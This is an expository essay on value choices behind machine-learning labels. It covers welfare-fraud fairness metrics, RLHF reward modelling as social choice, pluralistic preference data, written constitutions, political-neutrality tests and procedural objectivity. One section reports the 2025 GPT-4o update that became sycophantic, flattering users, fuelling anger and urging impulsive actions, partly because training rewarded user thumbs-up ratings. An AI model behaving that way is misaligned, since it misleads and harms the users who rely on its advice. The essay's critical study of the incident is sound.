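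The theorems rule out complete equality on certain combinations of measures, but a poor model can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far when it says it is "mathematically guaranteed" that reducing bias on one definition will increase it on another. In the example with base rates of 60% and 40%, suppose a model correctly flags 30 people in each group and wrongly flags 20 in the first and 6 in the second. Its false positive rates are 50% and 10%, and its false discovery rates are 40% and 17%. A better model correctly flags 40 and 30 and wrongly flags 10 in each group. Its false positive rates are 25% and 17%, and its false discovery rates are 20% and 25%. Both gaps have shrunk, and so has the gap in the overall share of people flagged, from 14 points to 10. Reweighting did widen the gap in false discovery rates in Amsterdam, but this resulted from the particular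 model and data and was not required by a theorem.

### Choosing a criterion

Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flags (the second row of the table), because it reasoned that needless investigations harm people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

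The city's reason arguably supports the false positive rate better than it supports the city's own measure. Had Smart Check wrongly flagged 13.70% of all applicants in both groups, it would still have flagged 34% of the faultless non-Dutch applicants, those who had done nothing to justify an investigation, compared with 26% of the faultless Dutch applicants. Because the city's measure divides by all applicants, it makes a group with a smaller share of faultless applicants look better protected than it is. Chouldechova shows that when a flag brings a fixed penalty, the difference between groups in the average penalty for innocent people is proportional to the difference in false positive rates. If an investigation delayed payment by 20 days, the first model would have delayed payment to faultless applicants by an average of 8.8 days if they were non-Dutch and 5.2 days if they were Dutch. Still,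 the city's measure is reasonable for someone who cares about how many needless investigations a community faces relative to its size.

The false discovery rate also has more in its favour than the city allowed. A Dutch applicant whom the first model flagged could complain that the city was investigating Dutch people on weaker evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues make a related point about calibration, which is that if the same score means different things for two groups, the people who use it have an incentive to treat those groups differently. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* suggests that equally reliable flags tend to matter more to the decision-maker, and equal error rates more to applicants. When a flag brings a benefit, as in the hospital programme that gave the sickest patients extra care, the patients with a grievance are those the software missed, so a hospital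 has more reason to compare false negative rates.

Somebody also has to choose the groups, as with worst-group loss. An earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), points out that two groups can have equal error rates overall but unequal rates among people with similar criminal records. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, warned the city that its reweighted model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women.

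The choice of a fairness criterion also affects how much each error counts. With calibrated scores, a single threshold makes a given mistake count the same whoever suffers it. When base rates differ, equal error rates usually require separate thresholds or weights, which make a false alarm count for more in one group than in the other. One argument for doing this comes from the Netherlands, where the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and another false accusation may do more harm to people with that history. But an applicant without a migrant background who is investigated on weaker evidence than a migrant would be could object that he had no part in the scandal and filled in his form correctly.

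## Training language models on preferences, written principles and user feedback

A content filter picks one of a few labels, but a chatbot can answer a request in countless ways, and nobody can write out the right answer to every request. Developers therefore start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Usually an annotator sees two answers to the same request and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. They then train the language model further so that it is more likely to produce answers that score highly.

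The label "Ana preferred the first answer" describes Ana, but a reward model trained on many such labels scores the answers themselves. How it turns the labels into scores depends on the loss.

### Fitting a reward to choices

Let *r(a)* be the reward of answer *a*. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

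$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers either one is 50%. If one response's reward is higher by one point, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers it is 73%, and a two-point lead raises this to 88%. The loss for each comparison is the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the annotator's actual choice.

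The formula assumes that every answer has a single score that is the same for all annotators. If Ana prefers one answer and Ben the other, the model treats their disagreement as chance, as though either might have chosen differently on another day. This is reasonable when annotators judge, for example, whether a summary leaves out the main point of an article. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if unrecorded influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted rewards generally rank answers by their average value to annotators.

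Later training can magnify a small difference in reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show this for an idealised case in which training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and *β* controls how far the language model may move from its starting point. A 55–45 split between two answers corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If the answers were equally likely at first and *β* is 20, the more popular one will make up 98% of the output.

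### Two camps and three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a neighbour's religion. Answer A is a sharp joke, B is a gentle one, and C is a polite refusal. Fifty-five percent of the annotators rank them A, B, C, and 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins its comparisons and the rewards that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss when A's reward is set at zero.

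| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sharp joke) | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B (gentle joke) | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C (refusal) | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority of annotators prefers A to each of its rivals, but the fitted reward ranks B first. The formula predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 45% do. More data will not correct this error, because it comes from fitting one scale to two groups with different preferences.

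Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the example follows a general pattern. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any reward, the rewards rank answers by average win rate, as does a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, so none is value-neutral. But the choice of rule matters little when annotators agree, because most reasonable rules then give the same ranking.

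There is a case for the Borda count, because everybody ranks the gentle joke first or second, while 45% rank the sharp joke last. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favouring broad acceptability, and report the standard complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Someone who thinks the majority should get its way will want the sharp joke, and someone who would rather give everyone a tolerable answer will want the gentle one.

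The influence of C is harder to defend. No annotator ranks the refusal first, but if the developer had left it out, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45 and earned the higher reward. The winner therefore depends on which answers the developer happened to show. The problem is worse with language models because they often produce many slightly reworded versions of the same answer, and each version counts as another competing answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives answers with many near-duplicates less weight in the loss. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

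The result can also change if the developer takes the routine step of replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then learns to rank answers by how many pairwise contests they win, and A comes first. When answers are ranked by average win rate instead, annotators who know the rule have a reason to lie. If the 55% pretend to prefer the refusal to the gentle joke, B's average win rate falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55.

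Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants and the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning the grants brings an average benefit of 3.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer an answer that leaves them out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefits from such comparisons, however many it has.

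Real reward models must also score every possible answer with one set of parameters, so improving the fit for some pairs can worsen it for others. The Borda result does not account for this limit. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can rank C above B even when every annotator prefers B.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset from Anthropic. In half of the dataset, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the more harmless one. The team removed the record of which criterion each annotator had used, then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

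| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of rewards, trained on both, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of rewards, trained on both, bottom 1% used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the bottom of its range cut the failures by about half compared with the ordinary model trained on both, but lowered helpfulness by two points. This works because a harmful answer gets a high reward by one standard and a low one by the other. But the bottom 1% is not a neutral summary of opinion, because if the range came from disagreement between people, a small group with strong objections could veto an answer that nearly everybody else wanted.

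The average and spread of a set of ratings can also hide a split between two groups of raters. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined repeated human ratings and found that they often form separate clusters rather than just scattering around an average. The paper's reward model can predict a distribution of scores with several peaks, and does so more often for answers people disagree about.

Comparisons reveal little about the size of a disagreement. If a model doubles every average reward and every spread, its predictions about who will prefer what stay the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough quality labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad", which it gets cheaply from other models. Those models' standards then influence the reward. Another option is to ask each annotator for more comparisons. If half of all annotators choose each answer,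 they may all be indifferent or belong to two opposed groups, and one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can distinguish them under fairly mild assumptions.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a way of answering that people would prefer to any alternative at least half of the time, rather than scoring answers on a single scale. This helps when majority preferences form a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because the chatbot can vary its answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such circles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That must depend on how varied their preferences are, since annotators who all agree will never produce a circle. The joke example has no circle, so Nash learning would always choose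 the sharp joke, which 45% of people like least.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, and trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity scores by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for using only unanimous ratings.

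The team concludes that disagreement is a useful signal, but averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed. The benefit may have come from information about how strongly people felt, which an average partly preserves. Replacing the five-point scale with yes-or-no ratings also weakened the effect, to 0.198. Requiring unanimity probably did badly because raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, which left little to train on. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity, so the experiment shows which method works best as scored by that model.

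Users may not see disagreement even when the reward preserves it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still reduce several acceptable answers to one target at the end.

### The raters and the answers they see

In 2022 OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Högberg and colleagues quote its developers' warning that this group was "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect. Later datasets have drawn on many more people.

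| | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Task | Choose the more helpful and honest answer, or the more harmless one | Rate each answer from 1 to 100 | Choose the best of four answers |

PRISM's participants came from 75 countries. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), they could talk to the models about anything, but the researchers asked them to say whether a conversation would be about values, something controversial, or neither. For its Community Alignment dataset, Meta hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour. Both datasets record personal preferences, so their labels work like survey answers. Anthropic's annotators had to apply a stated standard,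 though they still had to decide much of what "harmless" meant.

Who gives the ratings affects the resulting model. In experiments by Ali and colleagues, models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The men had rated the same answers as less toxic than the women had.

Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only among the answers it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model never offers the religious reply, the ratings cannot show that anyone wanted it.

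The team surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For everyday requests, participants chose between answers written to express different values, such as tradition against secular reasoning, or individual autonomy against economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. The models' answers in English leaned almost entirely towards secular reasoning and autonomy, and matched only 41% of human preferences. Only 15% of sets of four answers from a single model included one that expressed traditional values.

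The team's remedy was to ask a model for four answers that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Models fine-tuned on answers collected this way could learn any of the four values and beat their original versions in roughly 70–90% of comparisons, while those trained on ordinarily sampled answers stayed close to chance. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that the models learned what GPT-4o classifies as a traditional answer. The developer also has to decide which differences deserve representation, since a religious and a secular reply to grief both seem worth offering, but a false account of a drug's side effects does not.

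### Putting the judgement in a text

Developers can also write down what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of written principles to compare two answers, and its choices replace some of the human labels. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a long description of how its models should behave, and uses agreement with it as one of several rewards in training. A rubric is a more detailed set of instructions for a grader, often another model, on what to look for and how to score it.

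Unlike the unrecorded reactions of 40 contractors, a published set of principles gives critics a standard they can object to, as a forum's written guidelines do. Developers can also change a sentence without hiring new annotators, and apply the principles the same way in every country.

Someone still has to write the principles. Ali and colleagues object that fixed principles bypass human disagreement and risk enforcing a narrow set of values. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution also comes from combining preferences, over principles instead of answers, and that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict. If a constitution's writers disagreed about religious jokes, the published version may not show it, whereas a file of individual ratings would show where raters disagreed.

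The model that applies a written principle also makes much of the judgement. One trait Anthropic has used in training Claude is to avoid strong partisan stances where "reasonable people can disagree", so Claude has to decide which disputes are reasonable. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that vague principles fail in new situations and need constant patching. They give the example of automatic moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. Publishing a principle therefore lets people criticise it but does not settle how the model will interpret it.

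### When user ratings became a target

In April 2025, OpenAI learned how a reward can make a model depart from its written principles. It updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with several changes that had each looked useful alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update was rolled out on 24 and 25 April, and by 27 April it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

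OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings may not have been the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data.

The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. It had used the trial's thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage patterns to judge a model it had trained partly on thumbs-up ratings. Such a trial can't reveal a fault that users enjoy, just as test labels can't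 reveal an error that is also in the training labels.

Like the clicks behind an engagement ranking, the users' ratings were not false. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That is a judgement about which of a user's interests matter. It came from the Model Spec, which already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI could not have got it from the ratings.

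One proposed correction subtracts some reward from answers that merely agree with the user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) supports this but points out that it doesn't reward a model for disagreeing well. The paper also proposes rewarding a model for changing its position only when the user offers new evidence or an argument.

### Political neutrality as a target

OpenAI and Anthropic want their chatbots to be politically neutral, and in late 2025 both published ways to measure political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses questions written from different political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to defend Democratic health policy and one to defend Republican health policy.

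| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Test | About 500 questions on 100 topics, in five political slants | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics |
| Signs of bias | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, voicing the model's own opinions, one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals | Helping one side more than the other; also, ignoring opposing views and refusing |
| Main grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
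| Main result | GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier OpenAI models | Even-handedness of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% and 94% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the measures show that both companies take neutrality to mean even-handedness between parties, though they interpret it differently. A sycophantic chatbot that agreed with every user could do well on Anthropic's main score, because it would help both sides equally, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying the user's slant.

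Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's graders check whether the evidence is similarly strong on both sides of a pair. If one side has much better evidence, an accurate model will seem biased unless the grader allows for this. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate aim, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where several "legitimate viewpoints" exist. Somebody still has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. Both tests also concentrate on American politics, where the range of mainstream opinion differs from that in countries such as France or India.

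When Anthropic checked its grader against others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test. The models may have graded more carefully, or they may share a bias. In the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. OpenAI found that even the reference answers it had prepared as examples of objectivity did not get a perfect score.

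*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper, argues that a model can't avoid taking some position on a political topic, since even declining to answer may help one side, and that training data and annotators add further bias. It recommends approximating neutrality instead, but also says that neutrality is often impossible to evaluate, which makes it hard to know whether an approximation is getting closer. Some comparisons are easy, though, even without knowing what perfect neutrality would be. For example, a model that writes campaign speeches for both parties is more even-handed than one that writes them for only one.

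In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells US agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying it to contracts that December. The order binds only agencies, but *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* says it will probably affect publicly available models too, because steering a model is slow and expensive. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign, although Anthropic did not mention the order.

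The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and names no example from the right. A government may choose what it buys, but this choice of examples is not even-handed. Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias* quotes the researcher Thilo Hagendorff, who makes the opposite complaint. He objects to treating left-leaning answers as a fault because he thinks this works against training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Even if he is right that these aims lean left in current American politics, some left-leaning answers may have other causes.

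### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues think preferences and written principles both represent people's values poorly. A preference shows that someone put career before family, but not whether they did so out of ambition or social pressure. An addict's choice counts as a preference like any other. Preferences also leave out people's reasons for their views, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Written principles can include reasons, but nothing in the form of plain text distinguishes a value from a slogan.

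They propose "thick models of value", structured representations that would separate lasting values from passing impulses and show how one value supports another. The name comes partly from the philosophical distinction between thick and thin concepts. One version records a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a choice. If a user asks for help with their health, an assistant using such a model might find out that the user wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. The team compares the approach to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to choose what they say.

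The proposal is less neutral than the comparison suggests. The models are supposed to capture what most people would recognise as legitimate values and to exclude fads and addictions. But people disagree about where to draw that line, and relying on "most people" settles the disagreement by majority. Someone who plays video games for ten hours a day may regard mastery of the game as a value, while the model's designers call it compulsion. Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who "launder" preferences for bringing in outside ideas of what is good for people, but their own approach does the same, though more openly. An advantage of using preferences is that people don't have to justify their choices for them to count.

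The team also argues, correctly, that a preference model can't distinguish the rejection of slavery from an arbitrary change of taste. A structured model can, but only if somebody has specified which reasons are good. There is also little evidence so far that such models work. In the paper's comparison of the three approaches, the team describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

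If they did work, they would help developers understand why the two camps in the joke example disagree. Some annotators may rank the sharp joke last because they care about their neighbours' dignity, and others may rank it first because teasing is how they show affection. Knowing this might help developers find a fourth answer that both camps would like better, such as asking how well the user knows the neighbour. If no such answer exists, somebody still has to decide which joke the chatbot tells.

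## Testing, documenting and defending the choices

A forum that has chosen a definition of "toxic", a panel and a loss function may still want to call its labels objective. The labels aren't free of value judgements, but "objective" has other senses. Alexandrova cites a count of at least twenty in recent philosophy of science, then uses a shorter list from Heather Douglas. On that list, objectivity can mean getting at things as they really are, keeping bias out, or following a sound social process. Labels such as "toxic" are most likely to be objective in the last sense, usually called procedural objectivity. A result is procedurally objective if people reached it through an open and legitimate process that no person or group could hijack.

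### Two dangers and three rules

Alexandrova designed her procedure to prevent inattention (overlooking the value judgements behind a result) and imposition (forcing a standard on people who have good reason to reject it). The forum is guilty of inattention if its staff treat "toxic" as a technical term, and of imposition if it deletes posts under a standard that its users could reasonably refuse. She proposes three rules:

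1. State the value judgements that the methods and measures presuppose.
2. Check whether the finding survives disagreement about them.
3. If it doesn't, let the relevant parties settle the choice in open deliberation.

One sentence in an article is sometimes enough to follow the first rule, if it also acknowledges the alternatives. The rule is harder to follow when researchers have no theory of what they are measuring. One index of child well-being combines infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. The researchers seldom say what a child's well-being is, though nobody thinks it consists of these statistics.

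Measures of child well-being may still pass the second rule. At their best, they pick out conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and closer to other people. These conditions matter whether well-being consists in pleasure, satisfaction or a list of objective goods. Alexandrova calls this objectivity "on the cheap". Income fails the second rule. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves how people evaluate their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes a nation better off depends on the definition of well-being.

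Her model for consultation is an inquiry that the UK's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing and whether the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. It then settled the experts' disputes by including as many measures as it practically could, from life satisfaction to life expectancy. The forum can't do the same, because it has to either keep or remove each comment.

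The office relied on an online questionnaire, letters and public events, so it heard only from people who chose to respond. Alexandrova would prefer deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people hear from experts and discuss the question in small groups with a trained moderator. She would include scholars with rival approaches, the researchers who collect the data, the officials who use the results and a sample of the people affected.

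### Longino's and Douglas's accounts

Helen Longino had already tried to reconcile values with objectivity. In her view, data count as evidence for a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and those assumptions become legitimate by surviving criticism from many perspectives. Such criticism requires a community with places to publish it, a readiness to respond to it, public standards and equality of intellectual authority.

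Alexandrova finds this too general. Well-being researchers already work with many definitions, but they often choose a measure because it is easy to use or because their discipline has always used it. Reviewers of a toxicity dataset could likewise keep criticising its sample size without asking whether its definition of "toxic" is acceptable. A follower of Longino could answer that value judgements are background assumptions too, and that reviewers who overlook them are not doing what Longino recommends. If so, Alexandrova's rules are compatible with Longino's account and spell out what it requires in a special case.

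Douglas lets values guide the choice of topic and method but bars them from counting as evidence. Mixed claims complicate this ban because they contain a variable defined by a value judgement, and the definition partly determines the findings. Alexandrova imagines a researcher who believes that only virtuous people can flourish, builds this into a measure of well-being, and then finds that a community of sociopaths is doing badly. Alexandrova therefore accepts only a weaker form of impartiality, in which values play no further part once researchers have fixed their measures, methods and standards of evidence. The forum could meet this condition and still use a definition of "toxic" that its users find absurd.

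### Who decides, and what if they disagree?

Peters doubts that a new account is needed, because a claim of the form "if toxic means G" already makes its value judgement explicit. He adds that defining a concept could count as a step before science begins, which would leave the science itself value-free. He concedes that drawing the boundary there is itself a value judgement, and that scientists still often fail to state their definitions. The boundary makes little difference to the forum, because the same company writes the definition, trains the filter and deletes the posts, and is responsible for all three.

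In the master's thesis *Representation-Affecting Claims*, Gost (2023) accepts Alexandrova's proposals but finds gaps in the argument for them. One gap is that the parties may not agree on what a value judgement is. A policymaker who thinks value judgements must claim objective validity can deny that his own definition contains one. Scientists also have a motive to deny making value judgements, because people listen to them in policy debates as suppliers of facts.

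A definition can also do harm when nobody regards it as value-laden. Gost imagines economists who define labour as paid work, and everyone accepts this as merely a choice of topic. During a pandemic, the government relies on their research and compensates people only for lost wages. Unpaid workers, most of whom are women, get nothing for their extra burdens.

Gost would therefore judge a definition by whether it makes policymakers more likely to overlook people's "legitimate and relevant interests". This test suits labels well, because someone could see that the hospital's cost label left out untreated illness without first deciding whether "cost" expresses a value. But people who disagree about values will often disagree about which interests are legitimate, so the new definition has the same difficulty.

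Gost also asks why researchers should consult the public when elected representatives already speak for it. Gost answers in the thesis that consulting the people affected is the only way to ensure that all their relevant interests are discussed, and that experts supply information people need to work out what their interests are.

Consultation may also end without agreement. Alexandrova leaves the participants to choose their own voting rules, which raises the same problems as merging annotators' labels. In a sympathetic review of Alexandrova's book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, published under the same title, Besser thinks the rules don't ask too much of scientists. But Besser expects some readers to find that Alexandrova turns too quickly from philosophy to politics. If most of the forum's users vote that mocking a minority is harmless, the vote doesn't make it so. Alexandrova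 claims only that the outcome has some legitimacy and deserves trust at least from people who have been heard and whose views are "admissible in a democracy", so somebody has to decide which views qualify.

### Amsterdam's clients' council

Amsterdam consulted people on welfare about Smart Check, its model for selecting benefit applications to investigate. The Participatieraad is a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform. In late 2021 the developers gave the council a detailed presentation on the model's purpose, data and variables, and their bias analysis.

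In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It argued that using a person's year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed variables that might discriminate, took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, and went ahead with the pilot in 2023.

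According to the city's platform, citizens played a "crucial role" in development. They did influence the model, but the developers treated the council's objection to using it at all as a list of faults to correct. Alexandrova's rules are for consulting people about which measure to use, so they don't cover such an objection. They also leave open whether the people consulted have a veto. A veto would let 15 people block a policy that elected politicians support, but without one a city can hold a consultation and ignore the answer.

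Elected politicians eventually came to agree with the council. In November 2023 the adviser Hans de Zwart recommended ending the project because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The official in charge stopped it that month, and the city council backed the decision the following April. By then the model had scored real applicants. This one case is some evidence for consulting affected people early, even where elected representatives have the last word.

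The parties still disagree about what happened in the Smart Check pilot and about the values involved. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produce fewer false alarms, but the test for bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the pilot a failure and the model "both biased and ineffective". Pulitzer Center reports that one supporter, de Koning, saw Smart Check as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system, while de Zwart thought it threatened people's rights in a way no technical change could fix.

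### Testing on several ground truths

Some disagreements need no vote, because the conclusion is the same whoever is right. Developers can find these cases by turning Alexandrova's second rule into a procedure:

1. List the choices on which reasonable people differ, such as the definition, the question, the panel and the rule for merging answers.
2. Build a ground truth for each defensible option.
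3. Test the same model on all of them. If the training labels are also in dispute, train a model on each version and compare the results.
4. Report which conclusions hold throughout, and which choices overturn the others.

Suppose the forum compares two filters that delete equally few harmless comments by every standard it considers. The table gives the share of toxic comments each one catches (the numbers are invented).

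| Who decides what is toxic | Filter X | Filter Y |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of all annotators | 70% | 82% |
| A majority of annotators from the mocked group | 48% | 61% |
| Moderators applying rule 4 | 66% | 79% |

Y is better by all three standards, so the forum can choose it without settling whose standard is right. But it can't simply announce that Y catches three quarters of toxic comments, because members of the mocked group would disagree.

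In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) made a comparison of this kind in dermatology. They tested four models that identify which of 419 skin conditions a photograph shows. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they thought likely, sometimes with ties. Earlier studies had turned these rankings into a single label by giving a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second and 1/3 for each third, then picking the condition with the highest total.

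In one case reviewed by six dermatologists, the leading candidates were haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If tied conditions each get full points for their shared place, haemangioma ranks first with 3.5 points to melanoma's 3.33. A model then counts as correct if its top three suggestions include haemangioma, even if they leave out melanoma.

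Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with 1,000 plausible alternatives. A statistical model used the dermatologists' lists to draw repeated sets of probabilities for the conditions, and each draw had its own most likely condition. The less the researchers trusted the dermatologists, the more the draws varied. They did this with two statistical models, one based on the old points system and the other on Plackett–Luce, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. In the melanoma case, the first skin model's top three did not include melanoma. Its suggestions included the most likely condition in 70% of draws under Plackett–Luce and 52% under the points-based model. A second skin model, whose suggestions included both conditions, scored 100% and 99%.

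With a medium level of trust in the dermatologists, the most likely condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. A model's top-three accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the best and worst draws. The ranking of the four models also changed when the researchers required their top two or three suggestions to match the top two or three conditions in the draw exactly. That change came from the stricter definition of success as well as from different labels.

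Merging the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but did not remove it. A developer who reports accuracy "on high-risk cases" therefore has to decide which cases count as high-risk. Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures, and little of it to mistakes.

The study varied only the test labels, since the developers had trained all four models on the old points system. Its alternative labels also differ in how to combine the doctors' opinions and how far to trust them, but which disease a patient has is a factual question. To check whether a result holds when people disagree about values, the forum would need ground truths that define "toxic" differently, which it could compare in the same way.

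### Is it worth the cost?

Högberg and colleagues want researchers to routinely build several ground truths for the same problem and compare results on each. They acknowledge that this adds to the cost of building datasets and testing models, but argue that developers should weigh that cost against the consequences of overestimating a model's performance and adopting one that doesn't fit its setting.

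Some choices take more work to test than others. If the forum has kept its annotators' separate answers, it can test another merging rule with almost no extra work. Asking ten annotators a new question about each of 2,000 comments requires 20,000 new judgements. In some fields even one ground truth is hard to get. Högberg and colleagues mention a benchmark for personalised cancer immunotherapy that stayed in use despite doubts about its accuracy, because no other working benchmark existed.

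The benefit also varies with how ambiguous the data are. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Stutz and colleagues found noticeable uncertainty about the label for only 178 of the 10,000 test images (1.8%, although the paper gives 0.2%). They also cite work showing that noisy labels can still identify the best model on data as unambiguous as this. The forum would learn much more from a comparison, since its users disagree about many comments.

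A more basic difficulty is deciding which ground truths are defensible. Alexandrova objects to followers of Nagel that choosing which definitions to study requires a value judgement, but her own second rule faces the same objection. She can accept it more easily than they can because she never promised a value-free selection. Still, a developer who tests a filter on three similar definitions and calls the result "robust" has shown little. Publishing the annotators' separate answers would let critics add a definition the developer left out.

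### What dataset documentation should record

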